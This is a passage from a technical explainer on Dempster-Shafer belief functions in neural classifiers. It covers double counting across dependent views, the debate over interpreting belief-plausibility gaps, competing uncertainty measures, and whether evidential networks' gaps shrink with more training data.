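Dempster's ignorance mass excludes the conflict but still ranked the images almost as well. Ambiguous images probably yield evidence that is both smaller in total and more evenly divided, so the correlation alone cannot show whether a gap between belief and plausibility reflects missing evidence or conflicting evidence.

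The learned reliabilities had no measurable effect. When Sulc fed one head features corrupted with random noise, the network ranked that head as the least reliable in all three runs but still gave it a reliability above 0.9999. Sulc suggests that heads on a shared encoder disagree too little for the network to learn which ones are unreliable. The order of combination mattered little for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, changing it altered the masses by about 0.002 in total and did not change the predicted class of any image.

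### Views that repeat each other

Three output heads that share an encoder are hardly independent sources, but many systems combine different sensors, camera angles or descriptions of the same object, which researchers call views. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a room that looks like a bathroom in the colour image and the text but like a bedroom in the depth image. Whether two agreeing views should override a third depends on whether the two are separate evidence.

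Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, illustrate the danger with a car. Two cameras that face forward show a safe road, and a third, from another angle, shows a cyclist. Suppose that a forward camera puts 0.7 on "safe", the third camera puts 0.8 on "danger", and each leaves the rest on Θ. Dempster's rule gives:

| Cameras | m(safe) | m(danger) | m(Θ) |
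|---|---|---|---|
| One forward camera and the third | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Two identical forward cameras and the third | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The second forward camera adds no information, but it reverses the decision and halves the gap. Yager's rule does not prevent the reversal. With only one forward camera, "safe" gets 0.14 and "danger" gets 0.24, while with all three cameras combined at once, they get 0.18 and 0.07.

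Wang and colleagues tested existing methods by adding exact copies of views to four data sets. Adding four copies reduced the average accuracy of two methods by 33.0% and 35.7%, and of two others by 7.5% and 9.7%. In a smaller experiment with three classes, they averaged the views' outputs and added two near-copies of the view that identifies class 1. Confidence on class 1 rose by 5.6%, while accuracy fell slightly. On class 2, which depends on another view, accuracy fell by 4.3% and confidence by 11.2%. So repeated evidence can make a system too confident about one class and not confident enough about another, even without Dempster's rule.

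One remedy compares the evidence from each pair of views and discounts a view more heavily the more its evidence resembles another's. It also trains another head on all the views together. When four duplicate views were added, accuracy fell by only 3.4%. On 100Leaves, which describes leaves by shape, margin and texture, removing the discounting step lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 90.6%, but on a set of handwritten digits it made no difference.

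Similar masses are a questionable sign of dependence, though. Daniel imagines three people who judge the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910 from the previous day's forecast, a postcard and a newspaper photograph. If all three sources indicate sunshine, their masses may be identical, but this agreement doesn't make the sources any less independent. By contrast, two X-rays from the same session are dependent even if one is blurred and they produce different masses. A method that discounts similar evidence will correct for copied cameras, but it will also discount corroboration from independent sources. Dependence is determined by how the sources obtained their evidence, and the masses don't include that information.

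Denœux's cautious rule avoids double counting without estimating how dependent the sources are. For simple mass functions that support the same answer, it keeps the strongest support instead of adding up the weights of evidence. Two forward cameras with 0.7 on "safe" then give 0.7, and so would ten. Denœux tested the rule on simulated data with two classes and ten features, nine of which were correlated with each other to a chosen degree. The unrescaled form of Dempster's rule classified better when the features were independent, and the cautious rule classified better when the correlation was 0.5 or 0.9. The drawback is that ten equally convincing witnesses count as one even when they are truly independent. The cautious rule also doesn't resolve contradictions. For the lesion's colour and border, which support different answers, the cautious rule followed by rescaling gives the same masses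 as Dempster's.

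## What does the width of the interval measure?

People commonly read the interval between belief and plausibility in two ways. In the first, it contains an unknown true probability. In the urn example of Azzolini and colleagues, the true share of blue balls is somewhere between 10% and 70%. In the second, the interval shows how much evidence supports an answer and how much leaves it open, and it need not contain a true probability. Halpern and Fagin argue in *Two Views of Belief* (1990) that many of the known problems with belief functions come from confusing these two readings.

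### Two studies and two doctors

Suppose two studies each establish that at least half of all lesions of a certain type are malignant. Each study bounds the probability of malignancy to [0.5, 1]. Together they still give the same interval, because intersecting two identical intervals changes nothing.

Suppose two doctors examine the same lesion and both call it malignant. Each is reliable half of the time, independently of the other, and an unreliable doctor's opinion carries no information. Each opinion on its own puts mass 0.5 on malignant and 0.5 on Θ, which again gives [0.5, 1]. The chance that at least one doctor is reliable is 0.75, so Dempster's rule correctly gives [0.75, 1] for the two opinions combined.

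Using the rule on the studies would be a mistake. If 60% of these lesions are malignant, both studies are right, but the interval [0.75, 1] excludes the true share.

The doctors' interval isn't a bound on the probability of malignancy either. If only 5% of lesions at the clinic are malignant, combining this base rate with one doctor's opinion by Dempster's rule gives masses of 0.05 on malignant and 0.475 on benign before rescaling. The probability of malignancy is then 0.05/0.525, or about 0.095, which is far below the opinion's belief of 0.5 in malignancy, the lower end of its interval.

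Halpern and Fagin's distinction explains this. A belief function can be a generalised probability, which is updated when new facts arrive, or it can represent evidence, which they describe as something that turns one probability distribution into another. In the clinic, the doctor's opinion raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.095. On their account, Dempster's rule makes sense only for belief functions that represent evidence.

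### Pearl's objections and Shafer's replies

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, used the puzzle of the three prisoners to show that a gap can close for no good reason. Art, Bob and Carl each have a one-in-three chance of being the prisoner who will be executed. The guard knows who it is but may not tell Art his own fate. Art asks for the name of another prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl. If Bob is the victim, the guard had to name Carl. If Art is the victim, the guard could have named either of the others, and nobody knows the probability $q$ of choosing Carl. Art's probability of execution is then

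$$\frac{q/3}{q/3 + 1/3} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

which lies anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

Dempster's rule gives a different result. Before the guard speaks, it assigns mass 1/3 to each of "Bob dies and the guard names Carl", "Carl dies and the guard names Bob", and "Art dies and the guard names either". The guard's answer contradicts only the case in which Carl dies. Rescaling the remaining masses gives Art the interval [0.5, 0.5]. Its width is zero, as it would be if the probability were known exactly, although $q$ is as unknown as before.

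Art's belief in his own execution would also have risen from 1/3 to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. Pearl objects that if either answer would raise the belief to 1/2, it should have been 1/2 already.

Such results can also arise without rescaling, as Pearl shows with a bet. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which. Paul gets $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul's chance of winning is 1/2 whichever sandwich Mary made. But neither heads nor tails alone proves that Paul wins or rules it out, so the belief in winning is 0 and the plausibility is 1. The gap of 1 does not measure ignorance about Paul's chance of winning, which is known exactly.

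According to Pearl, belief measures the probability that the evidence proves an answer, which can be much lower than the probability that the answer is true. Pearl doubts that this is usually the quantity people need. An engineer deciding whether to replace a circuit component wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence rules out every other explanation. Pearl concludes that the gap between belief and plausibility reflects neither the degree of conflict in the evidence nor the degree of ignorance.

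Another problem with the bounds reading is that some simple bounds match no belief function. Suppose we know only that each of three classes has a probability of at most 1/2. A matching belief function would give every class a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2. A belief of 0 means no mass on single classes, so every unit of mass would count towards the plausibility of at least two classes. The three plausibilities would then have to add up to at least 2, but they add up to only 1.5.

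In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer answered that belief functions got their name precisely to distinguish them from probability bounds. Shafer's standard example is a witness, Betty, who reports that a tree has fallen on Shafer's car. About 90% of similar witnesses have been reliable, so the belief that a tree fell is 0.9. That 90% is a frequency among witnesses, not among cars, and Betty's reliability bears on the tree only because of what she happened to report this time. Shafer calls the set of probability distributions that respect such a belief function "a purely mathematical construct, with no conceptual significance".

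In the prisoners example, Shafer blames the way the guard chooses what to reveal. A Bayesian who conditioned only on the fact that Carl will go free would also arrive at 1/2. The guard never names Art, so the information is biased, and Dempster's rule requires evidence that is not selected with this bias. Shafer also rejects Pearl's principle about the two answers as a general rule because it fails for sets of probabilities too. Under the bounds reading, Art's probability starts at exactly 1/3 and becomes the interval [0, 0.5] whichever name the guard gives, so the answer increases the interval's width from 0 to 0.5.

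In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl found Shafer's conditions for using the rule hard to define and hard to test in practice. This seems fair, and it matters for neural networks because nobody checks whether a network's features meet those conditions. But Pearl agreed with Shafer that the set of probabilities bounded by the interval has no conceptual meaning, and reported that most of the other commentators also rejected the interval as a range of possible probabilities.

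Enrique Ruspini's *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* derives belief from probabilities over states of knowledge, and shows that any compatible probabilities for the actual state of the world must lie within the Dempster-Shafer bounds. Smets instead treats the transferable belief model as a theory in its own right, which needs no underlying probabilities.

### What the networks rely on

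Prototype networks and Denœux's masses for softmax need the evidence reading because both build their intervals with Dempster's rule. Each feature or prototype is treated as a source of evidence, like one doctor's opinion. An interval of [0.47, 0.53] for malignant does not imply that between 47% and 53% of similar lesions are malignant. Networks that combine several heads with Yager's rule also need this reading, since conflict between heads is meaningful only if the heads are separate sources.

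Denœux's regression network, ENNreg, combines prototypes in the same way, but its calibration test treats the belief in a range as a lower limit on how often the range contains the true value, as in the other reading. ENNreg's intervals for the strength of concrete were too narrow at first, so combining evidence does not by itself guarantee valid bounds.

Only the evidence reading applies to evidential deep learning. Its formula matches Walley's bounds on the next draw from the bag of marbles, which would allow either reading if a network's evidence came from counting draws, but it does not.

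For the random-set network, *Epistemic Deep Learning* plots belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on the probability of the predicted class, and uses the width of the credal set as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Training partly supports interpreting the interval as bounds, because it fits the output for each set to how often the correct class is in that set. However, no term in the loss requires the interval to contain the true probability.

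### Five numbers for one prediction

With two classes, both have the same gap between belief and plausibility, which equals the ignorance mass. With more classes, the gaps can differ, so anyone who wants a single score has to choose how to summarise them. Five ways of doing this are common.

The simplest is the gap of the top class, meaning the class with the highest pignistic probability. Another is the ignorance mass $m(\Theta)$. Non-specificity, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed in 1985, also counts mass on smaller sets and weights each set by the logarithm of its size:

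$$N(m) = \sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 |A|$$

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. Mass on a single class adds nothing, and a mass of 1 on a pair adds one bit. The volume of the credal set measures how much room the compatible distributions take up, here as a share of the space of all distributions. Finally, the entropy of the pignistic distribution is

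$$H = -\sum_{c} \mathrm{BetP}(c)\,\log_2 \mathrm{BetP}(c)$$

For a classifier of cats, foxes and rabbits, these numbers put the same predictions in very different orders:

| Masses | Gap of top class | m(Θ) | Non-specificity | Volume | Pignistic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on cat, 0.4 on Θ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| 1 on {cat, fox} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 on cat, 0.5 on {fox, rabbit} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
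| 1/3 on each class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 1 on Θ | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |

Leaving aside the last row, which is complete ignorance, the most uncertain prediction depends on the measure. The gap of the top class and non-specificity are highest for "cat or fox". The ignorance mass and the volume are highest for the prediction with 0.4 on Θ. Pignistic entropy is highest for the prediction with known, equal odds, which involves no ignorance.

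The gap of the top class is zero in the third row, where the evidence settles the probability of a cat but does not help to choose between fox and rabbit. The ignorance mass is zero in both the second and third rows, although the evidence leaves a choice open in each. Of the five measures, only non-specificity is positive whenever some mass leaves a choice open and zero when none does. The sum of the gaps over all classes also has this property. It would be 1.2, 2, 1, 0 and 3 for the rows of the table, which ranks them in the same order as non-specificity.

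The choice of measure matters much less for an evidential network, which puts mass only on single classes and on Θ. With an ignorance mass of $u$ and $K$ classes, the top gap is $u$, the non-specificity is $u \log_2 K$ and the volume is $u^{K-1}$. All three increase with $u$, so they rank a network's predictions in the same order. The rankings can differ for networks that assign mass to intermediate sets, such as random-set networks and Denœux's version of softmax.

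### Why volume fails with more than two classes

Volume seems the most natural measure under the bounds reading, since a larger set of possible probabilities should mean more uncertainty. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, tested volume against a list of requirements for a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Such a measure should be bounded and continuous, never be larger for a subset of a credal set than for the whole set, and fall to zero as the lower and upper probabilities meet.

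With two classes, volume meets all of these requirements. The credal set is then a line segment, and its volume is the segment's length, which is proportional to the gap between belief and plausibility.

With three classes, the space of all distributions is a triangle, and volume becomes area. Sale and colleagues consider credal sets that become flatter until only a line segment is left. The area goes to zero, but the segment still contains many different distributions. For a photograph with mass $1-t$ on {cat, fox} and $t$ on Θ, the area is $1-(1-t)^2$ of the whole triangle, which is 0.19 for $t = 0.1$, 0.02 for $t = 0.01$ and 0 when the evidence rules out the rabbit completely, while the interval for cat stays at [0, 1]. As a measure of uncertainty, volume is therefore zero whenever the probability of one class is known exactly, even if the other probabilities could still take a wide range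 of values.

Switching from area to length once the set is flat would repair this, but Sale and colleagues show that it breaks other requirements. The measure then jumps when the set becomes flat, and part of a set can get a higher value than the whole. For example, a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.4 has an area of 0.1, but its base has a length of 0.5.

They also argue that volume becomes unstable as the number of classes grows, because tiny shifts of the boundary then change it drastically. In the formula for evidential networks, if the ignorance mass drops from 1 to 0.9, the volume falls to 0.81 of its maximum with three classes, to 0.39 with ten and to about 0.00003 with a hundred. With a hundred classes, volume would therefore indicate almost no epistemic uncertainty in a network that had almost no evidence.

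### Non-specificity and conflict

Volume is one of many proposed measures of uncertainty. Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026) collect 65 of them in *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, 43 from the last decade. Most researchers in the field now accept that a mass function contains two kinds of uncertainty. Non-specificity comes from mass on large sets, and conflict comes from mass spread over rival sets. This conflict is a property of a single mass function, whereas κ measures conflict between two sources before combination.

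Yager proposed one of the first conflict measures in 1983:

$$C(m) = -\sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 \mathrm{Pl}(A)$$

A focal set adds to it only if some of the remaining mass falls on sets that don't overlap it. In 1988, Lamata and Moral added this measure to non-specificity to get the first measure of total uncertainty. For the three lesions whose probability of malignancy is 0.5, with Dempster's rule for the second, the results are:

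| Situation | Non-specificity | Conflict C(m) | Sum | Pignistic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour and border disagree | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Known even odds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is the same for the blurred photograph and the well-documented lesion, so a doctor cannot use it to judge whether a better photograph would help. The conflict measure is also misleading, because it is highest for the known even odds, where no evidence contradicts any other. It measures how divided the mass is, which happens with chance as well as with contradiction. The dissonance score of evidential networks has the same limitation.

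Pellegrini and Brunelli object to adding conflict and non-specificity. The sum gives them equal weight, which nobody has justified, and a fall in one can cancel a rise in the other. The two also have different ranges. With three classes, in a total that Pal and colleagues proposed, conflict can reach 2.81 bits when all seven non-empty sets have equal mass, but non-specificity cannot exceed 1.58 bits.

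### Properties in dispute

Ordinary probability theory has a standard measure, Shannon entropy, which a short list of requirements determines uniquely. Researchers have tried to do the same for belief functions. Pellegrini and Brunelli list five requirements as the most widely accepted:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic consistency | With mass only on single answers, the measure equals Shannon entropy |
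| Set consistency | With all mass on one set, it equals the logarithm of the set's size |
| Additivity | For two unrelated questions, the joint uncertainty is the sum of the separate ones |
| Subadditivity | For any two questions, the joint uncertainty is at most that sum |
| Monotonicity | Lowering beliefs never lowers the uncertainty |

Researchers disagree even about these requirements. Deng and Wang, who proposed their own measure in 2021, reject both consistency requirements and see no need for additivity or subadditivity. Others question monotonicity because it doesn't fit Dempster's rule.

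Probabilistic consistency matters most for anyone who wants to measure ignorance. It requires a measure to equal Shannon entropy when the lower and upper probabilities are equal. Shannon entropy is positive for a fair coin, so any such measure counts chance as uncertainty. For that reason, Sale and colleagues instead required the measure to be zero when the two probabilities are equal. Researchers who disagree about probabilistic consistency may want to measure different things.

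The field has not been strict about its own rules. The most influential measure since 2016 is Deng entropy, which divides each mass by the number of non-empty subsets of its focal set before taking the logarithm:

$$-\sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 \frac{m(A)}{2^{|A|}-1}$$

If all the mass is on {cat, fox}, the measure gives 1.58 bits, although set consistency requires 1. It also gives 1.58 bits when three classes are known to be equally likely, so that case counts as no more uncertain than knowing only that the class is cat or fox. Pellegrini and Brunelli complain that such criticism has hardly slowed the flow of new variants. They also suggest that the right measure depends on how belief is interpreted, and note that proposals for new measures almost never specify an interpretation.

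### Which measures mix ignorance with something else

Sorted by what raises them, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Rises with ignorance | Rises with conflict or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of top class | Only ignorance about that class | No |
| m(Θ) | Only mass on the whole frame | No |
| Non-specificity, sum of gaps | Yes | No |
| Volume of the credal set | Not if the set is flat | No |
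| Conflict measures | No | Yes, without separating the two |
| Pignistic entropy, total uncertainty, Deng entropy | Yes | Yes |

Maximum entropy, the highest Shannon entropy of any distribution in the credal set, also belongs to the last group. With three classes, it is 1.58 bits for complete ignorance, for known equal odds, and for a mass of 1/3 on cat and 2/3 on Θ.

A "no" in the last column applies only to the final masses. If Yager's rule has already moved the conflict to Θ, or if training has put mass on {cat, fox} because the two classes overlap, non-specificity will include that mass, and no formula applied to the final masses can separate it out.

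In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal converted the predictions of six kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10 into credal sets and compared them. Entropy closely followed the confidence of the prediction, while non-specificity was almost unrelated to it. This fits the idea that non-specificity adds information that a single probability lacks. But random noise would also be unrelated to confidence, so the comparison cannot show that the extra information is about ignorance.

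## Does the gap shrink as training data grow?

If the gap between belief and plausibility measures missing evidence, it should narrow when relevant evidence arrives. It does so in Walley's bag of marbles, where, with $s=2$, the interval for a colour has width $2/(n+2)$ after $n$ draws. The width is 0.25 after 6 draws, 0.02 after 98 and 0.002 after 998. The new data must be relevant, since in Young's example the uncertainty at input 1 does not change however many observations are made at input 0. For a network, a fair test is to collect more examples of the kinds already in the training set, train again, and compare the gaps on inputs of those kinds.

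There is reason to expect, even before any experiment, that the gap will not shrink, because training minimises an average over examples. Suppose a clinic collects ten times as many lesion photographs, and the share of malignant cases stays the same for every type of lesion. The average loss is then the same function of the network's outputs, so the same outputs minimise it and the gap is unchanged. Bayesian inference avoids this by adding up the evidence from all the examples and weighing the total against a single prior (the distribution that represents the state of knowledge before any data), so ten times as many examples count ten times as much.

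### A fixed target for the evidence

For evidential deep learning, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly which output the loss favours. They first showed that several losses with different names and motivations are equivalent. For an input with label $y$, each amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[-\ln \pi_y\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0)\big]$$

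Here $\alpha$ is the network's list of Dirichlet parameters for the input, $\pi$ is a vector of class probabilities drawn from that distribution, and $\alpha_0$ is the prior, usually a list of ones. The first term rewards probability on the correct class. The second penalizes departure from the prior, with a weight λ that the designer chooses.

Now let $p_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for this input, and write $\nu = 1/\lambda$. Averaging the loss over the labels and multiplying it by ν gives

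$$-\nu \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \mathbb{E}[\ln \pi_k] + \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0)\big]$$

The density of the prior is a product of powers of the $\pi_k$, and the first term is the logarithm of another such product. One can therefore merge the two terms by adding the exponents:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0 + \nu p)\big] + \text{constant}$$

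A Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the loss is lowest at $\alpha = \alpha_0 + \nu p$. The number of training examples does not appear in this target.

A Bayesian who started from the prior $\alpha_0$ and then saw ν labels, a share $p_k$ of them in class $k$, would end up with exactly this distribution. So ν works like a count of observations, but the designer picks the count in advance and the loss applies it to every input. With ten classes and a prior of ones, the parameters add up to $10+\nu$ and the ignorance mass tends to $10/(10+\nu)$. For a class whose true probability is 0.6, the limits are:

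| Penalty weight λ | ν | Ignorance mass | Interval | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | [0.30, 0.80] | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | [0.55, 0.64] | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | [0.59, 0.60] | 0.60 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | [0.599, 0.600] | 0.60 |

With a weight of 0.01, the ignorance mass settles at 10/110 whether the training set has a thousand examples per class or a billion. The interval contains the true probability in every row, since it always runs from $(1-u)p_k$ to $(1-u)p_k+u$, where $u$ is the ignorance mass. But its width reflects only the designer's choice of λ. Heavy penalties also pull the mean prediction towards 0.1, the value for ten equally likely classes, and more data do not undo this.

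The target also doesn't depend on how common an input is, so a type of lesion with ten records has the same limiting ignorance mass as one with ten thousand. Suppose each type is malignant half of the time. With two classes and ν = 100, the standard deviation of the target distribution is about 0.05. This is right for a type with 100 records, where the observed share of malignant cases typically misses the true share by 0.05. For a type with 10,000 records, the typical error is 0.005, so the network's distribution is ten times too wide. For a type with four records, the error is 0.25, so the distribution is five times too narrow.

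The method also measures chance incorrectly. Researchers usually measure aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the probability vectors under the Dirichlet distribution. For a fair coin this should be 1 bit, but the target gives 0.94 bits with ν = 10 and 0.99 bits with ν = 100. Shen and colleagues confirmed on real data that this quantity changes with λ, although aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the world and should not depend on a training setting.

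The theorem doesn't apply exactly to the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues (2018). It covers a squared-error version that penalises evidence for all classes, though the fixed target then has no simple formula. The original penalty leaves out the evidence for the correct class, which *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) criticises because nothing then limits that evidence. Under the original loss, the best gap is zero for a clearly labelled photograph but 0.89 for the lesion with even odds, however many records there are. The gap's limit therefore depends on how much the classes overlap, which is the kind of uncertainty the gap was supposed to leave out.

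### What happens in trained networks

A theorem about the lowest possible loss assumes a network flexible enough to reach it. To see whether real networks come close, Shen and colleagues trained evidential models on samples of different sizes and measured accuracy and average epistemic uncertainty on held-out test data. Accuracy rose with the sample size, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. They found the same pattern with simulated points from two-dimensional bell-shaped distributions.

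They measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing the class probabilities would reduce uncertainty about the label, not the gap itself. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for $K$ classes, mutual information is about $(K-1)/(2S)$ when the sum $S$ of the Dirichlet parameters is large. The gap is the ignorance mass, $K/S$, so with ten classes mutual information is about 0.45 times the gap, and if one hardly changes, the other hardly changes either.

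### Earlier objections, and an error in a proof

Shen and colleagues refined a criticism that Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman made in 2022. They had proposed two requirements for a network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities. Its epistemic uncertainty should fall as the sample grows, and with unlimited data the distribution should shrink to a single point. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that minimising a loss cannot satisfy both requirements. According to Shen and colleagues, their argument was that without a penalty the distribution collapses to a point however few examples there are, with too large a penalty it never becomes a point, and with too small a penalty the uncertainty does not fall as it should.

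Shen and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs of the last two parts. The proofs take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a point to be 0, which is correct for a list of discrete outcomes but not for a continuous quantity. A uniform distribution on an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, which is 0 at a width of 1, about −4.6 at a width of 0.01, and falls without limit as the width goes to zero. After the correction, the claim about small penalties no longer holds. The claim about large penalties still holds, in a stronger form, because with the fixed target no positive penalty lets the distribution shrink to a point.

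In a second paper, from 2023, Bengs and the same two colleagues asked whether a better loss could solve the problem. A proper scoring rule is a score that is best on average for forecasters who report what they really believe, and cross-entropy is one for ordinary probabilities. They gave theoretical reasons why practically no such rule exists for distributions over probabilities. Suppose one box holds fair coins, and in another box half of the coins always land heads and half always land tails. If someone tosses each coin once, both boxes produce heads half of the time, and no score computed from the tosses can distinguish them. A training set that contains each photograph once, with one label, has the same limitation.

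*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution to show what the right answer would look like. It is built by repeatedly drawing a fresh training set of size $N$, training an ordinary classifier on it, and recording the prediction for the same input. The spread of these predictions shows how much the result depends on which examples the training set happened to contain. For a well-behaved classifier, the spread narrows as $N$ grows, which is what the test requires.

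They then compared evidential networks with this reference in a simulation, where they could draw unlimited training sets. Each training input was a single number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label varied smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 training points and estimated the reference from 100 fresh training sets. Without a penalty, the usual type of evidential loss produced extremely narrow distributions. With a penalty of 0.01, the distributions were wider but still differed substantially from the reference at all three sample sizes, most of all for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data.

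The other type of loss in their study scores only the average prediction, which left the network's evidence largely arbitrary. Forty networks trained on the same 1,000 points, differing only in their random starting weights, ended up with widely varying Dirichlet parameters. This happened because parameters of 2 and 2 predict the same even odds as 200 and 200, so the loss is the same for both. Adding a penalty reduced the variation because it favors the fit closest to the prior among equally good ones.

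These results give the most reason to be cautious about the numbers themselves. In their theorem on penalties, Jürgens and colleagues prove only that, for any data source, the network differs from the reference for some penalty weight and some input. A designer might still get the right width for one input and one sample size by luck or by tuning, as in the lesion example with 100 records. That match would not last after the clinic collected more data, because the target is fixed.

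### Networks that assign belief to sets

Random-set networks have a different loss, which leads to a different limit. The argument below is derived from the loss, not quoted from a paper.

For a given input and a set $A$ in the network's budget, let $P(A)$ be the true probability that the correct class is in $A$, and let $b$ be the network's belief in $A$. The expected cross-entropy for this set is

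$$-P(A)\ln b - (1-P(A))\ln(1-b)$$

and its derivative with respect to $b$ is $(b-P(A))/(b(1-b))$. This is zero only at $b = P(A)$, so the best output for each set is the probability of the set. Probabilities add up. If a photograph of its kind shows a cat 60% of the time, a fox 30% and a rabbit 10%, the best outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the single classes and 0.9 for {cat, fox}. The mass on the pair is then 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0. The same subtraction gives zero for every larger set, and the single classes add up to 1, which leaves nothing for Θ. The two extra terms in the loss are also zero at this point, so they do not move it. The belief function has become an ordinary probability distribution, and every gap is zero.

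So the gap vanishes with unlimited data, as it should. But the same calculation also gives a zero gap for small samples. If the training set contains ten such photographs (six cats, three foxes and a rabbit), the loss is lowest at the same beliefs, and the gap is zero. If it contains only one photograph, of a cat, the best outputs are 1, 0 and 0 for the single classes and 1 for the pair, and the gap is again zero. The labels don't train the network to leave mass on a pair when it has seen few examples.

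A trained random-set network has gaps only because its outputs miss these targets. Suppose that the true probabilities are 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for fox and 0.2 for rabbit, so the belief in {cat, fox} should be 0.8:

| | Bel({cat}) | Bel({fox}) | Bel({rabbit}) | Bel({cat, fox}) | Gap for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outputs | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Network A | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
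| Network B | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0 |

Both networks have errors of the same size. In network A, the mass on the pair is 0.09 and the mass on Θ is 0.01. In network B, the mass on the pair is −0.09, and the repair step removes it. More data should reduce both kinds of error, so the gap will probably narrow as the training set grows. But the gap reflects errors in only one direction. It would also be unaffected by errors that leave the belief in the pair equal to the sum of the beliefs in cat and fox, such as 0.1 in cat, 0.7 in fox and 0.8 in the pair.

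Manchingal and colleagues present the size of the credal set as a measure of the uncertainty that comes from training sets of limited size and quality. Their average gap for the predicted class was 0.001 on MNIST, 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and 0.238 on ImageNet. ImageNet had the most training images, about 1.17 million against 50,000 for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10, but the fewest per class, about 1,170 against 5,000 for MNIST and 4,000 for CIFAR-10. The gap was therefore wider where there were fewer images per class, as expected if it measures uncertainty from limited data. But ImageNet is also harder, with 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and an accuracy of 79.9%, which could explain its wider gap. Training the same network on growing portions of one data set would separate these explanations.

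### Networks that measure distance

In a prototype network, the formula for support has no term for the number of examples a prototype summarises, so a cat prototype that summarises ten photographs can give the same support as one that summarises ten thousand. Training on more data changes the support only indirectly, by moving the prototypes or changing their parameters.

The loss may not determine the gap. Suppose there are two classes, and each class's score is its belief plus half of the ignorance mass, which is the mass on Θ. The expected cross-entropy is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the network can match them with masses of 0.9 and 0.1 on the classes and 0 on Θ, or with 0.8 and 0 on the classes and 0.2 on Θ. If a lesion is equally likely to belong to either class, any ignorance mass from 0 to 1 can give the lowest loss. The ignorance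 mass the network learns depends on its starting point and the shape of the distance function, not on how many lesions doctors have recorded.

In Denœux's 1995 classifier, the gap does shrink as examples accumulate around the input, because the classifier uses the nearest training examples themselves and these get closer. Suppose it uses five neighbours, all cats, each with a maximum support of 0.9 and the same rate of fading as in the earlier examples. The ignorance mass is 0.92 when the neighbours are at a distance of 2, 0.13 at a distance of 1, and 0.002 at 0.5. The gap shrinks more slowly when there are more features. Halving the typical distance to the neighbours takes about four times as many examples with two features, and about a thousand times as many with ten.

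The gap can shrink even when the interval is far from the true class frequency. Suppose 60% of the animals that resemble the input are cats and 40% are foxes, so that a typical set of five neighbours contains three cats and two foxes. If these neighbours are almost identical to the input, Dempster's rule gives cat the interval [0.909, 0.910], although only 60% of such animals are cats. The rule treats the neighbours as independent evidence about the class of this one animal, and if each is 90% reliable, three cats against two foxes is strong evidence for cat. More training data would not correct the error while the number of neighbours stays at five.

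Some Dirichlet networks do include the number of examples in the formula for evidence. In the Posterior Network, a 2020 design that Shen and colleagues analyse, the evidence for a class is the number of training examples of that class times the density of the class's features at the input. Doubling the training set therefore doubles the evidence if the density stays the same. However, the network trains with a fixed-target loss, which is still lowest when the total evidence equals ν. The feature layers could keep the evidence at ν by spreading the examples out. With six features, stretching all distances by about 12% halves the density and cancels the doubling.

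The cosine prototype layer of Tang and colleagues is designed to limit the evidence for each class. It computes that evidence from the angle between the input's features and the class prototype, ignoring the length of the feature vector, so even a perfect match yields a limited amount. Two learned numbers, a scale and a threshold, set the limit. This keeps confidence from growing without bound, but it also keeps the gap above a minimum size, however much data supports the prediction.

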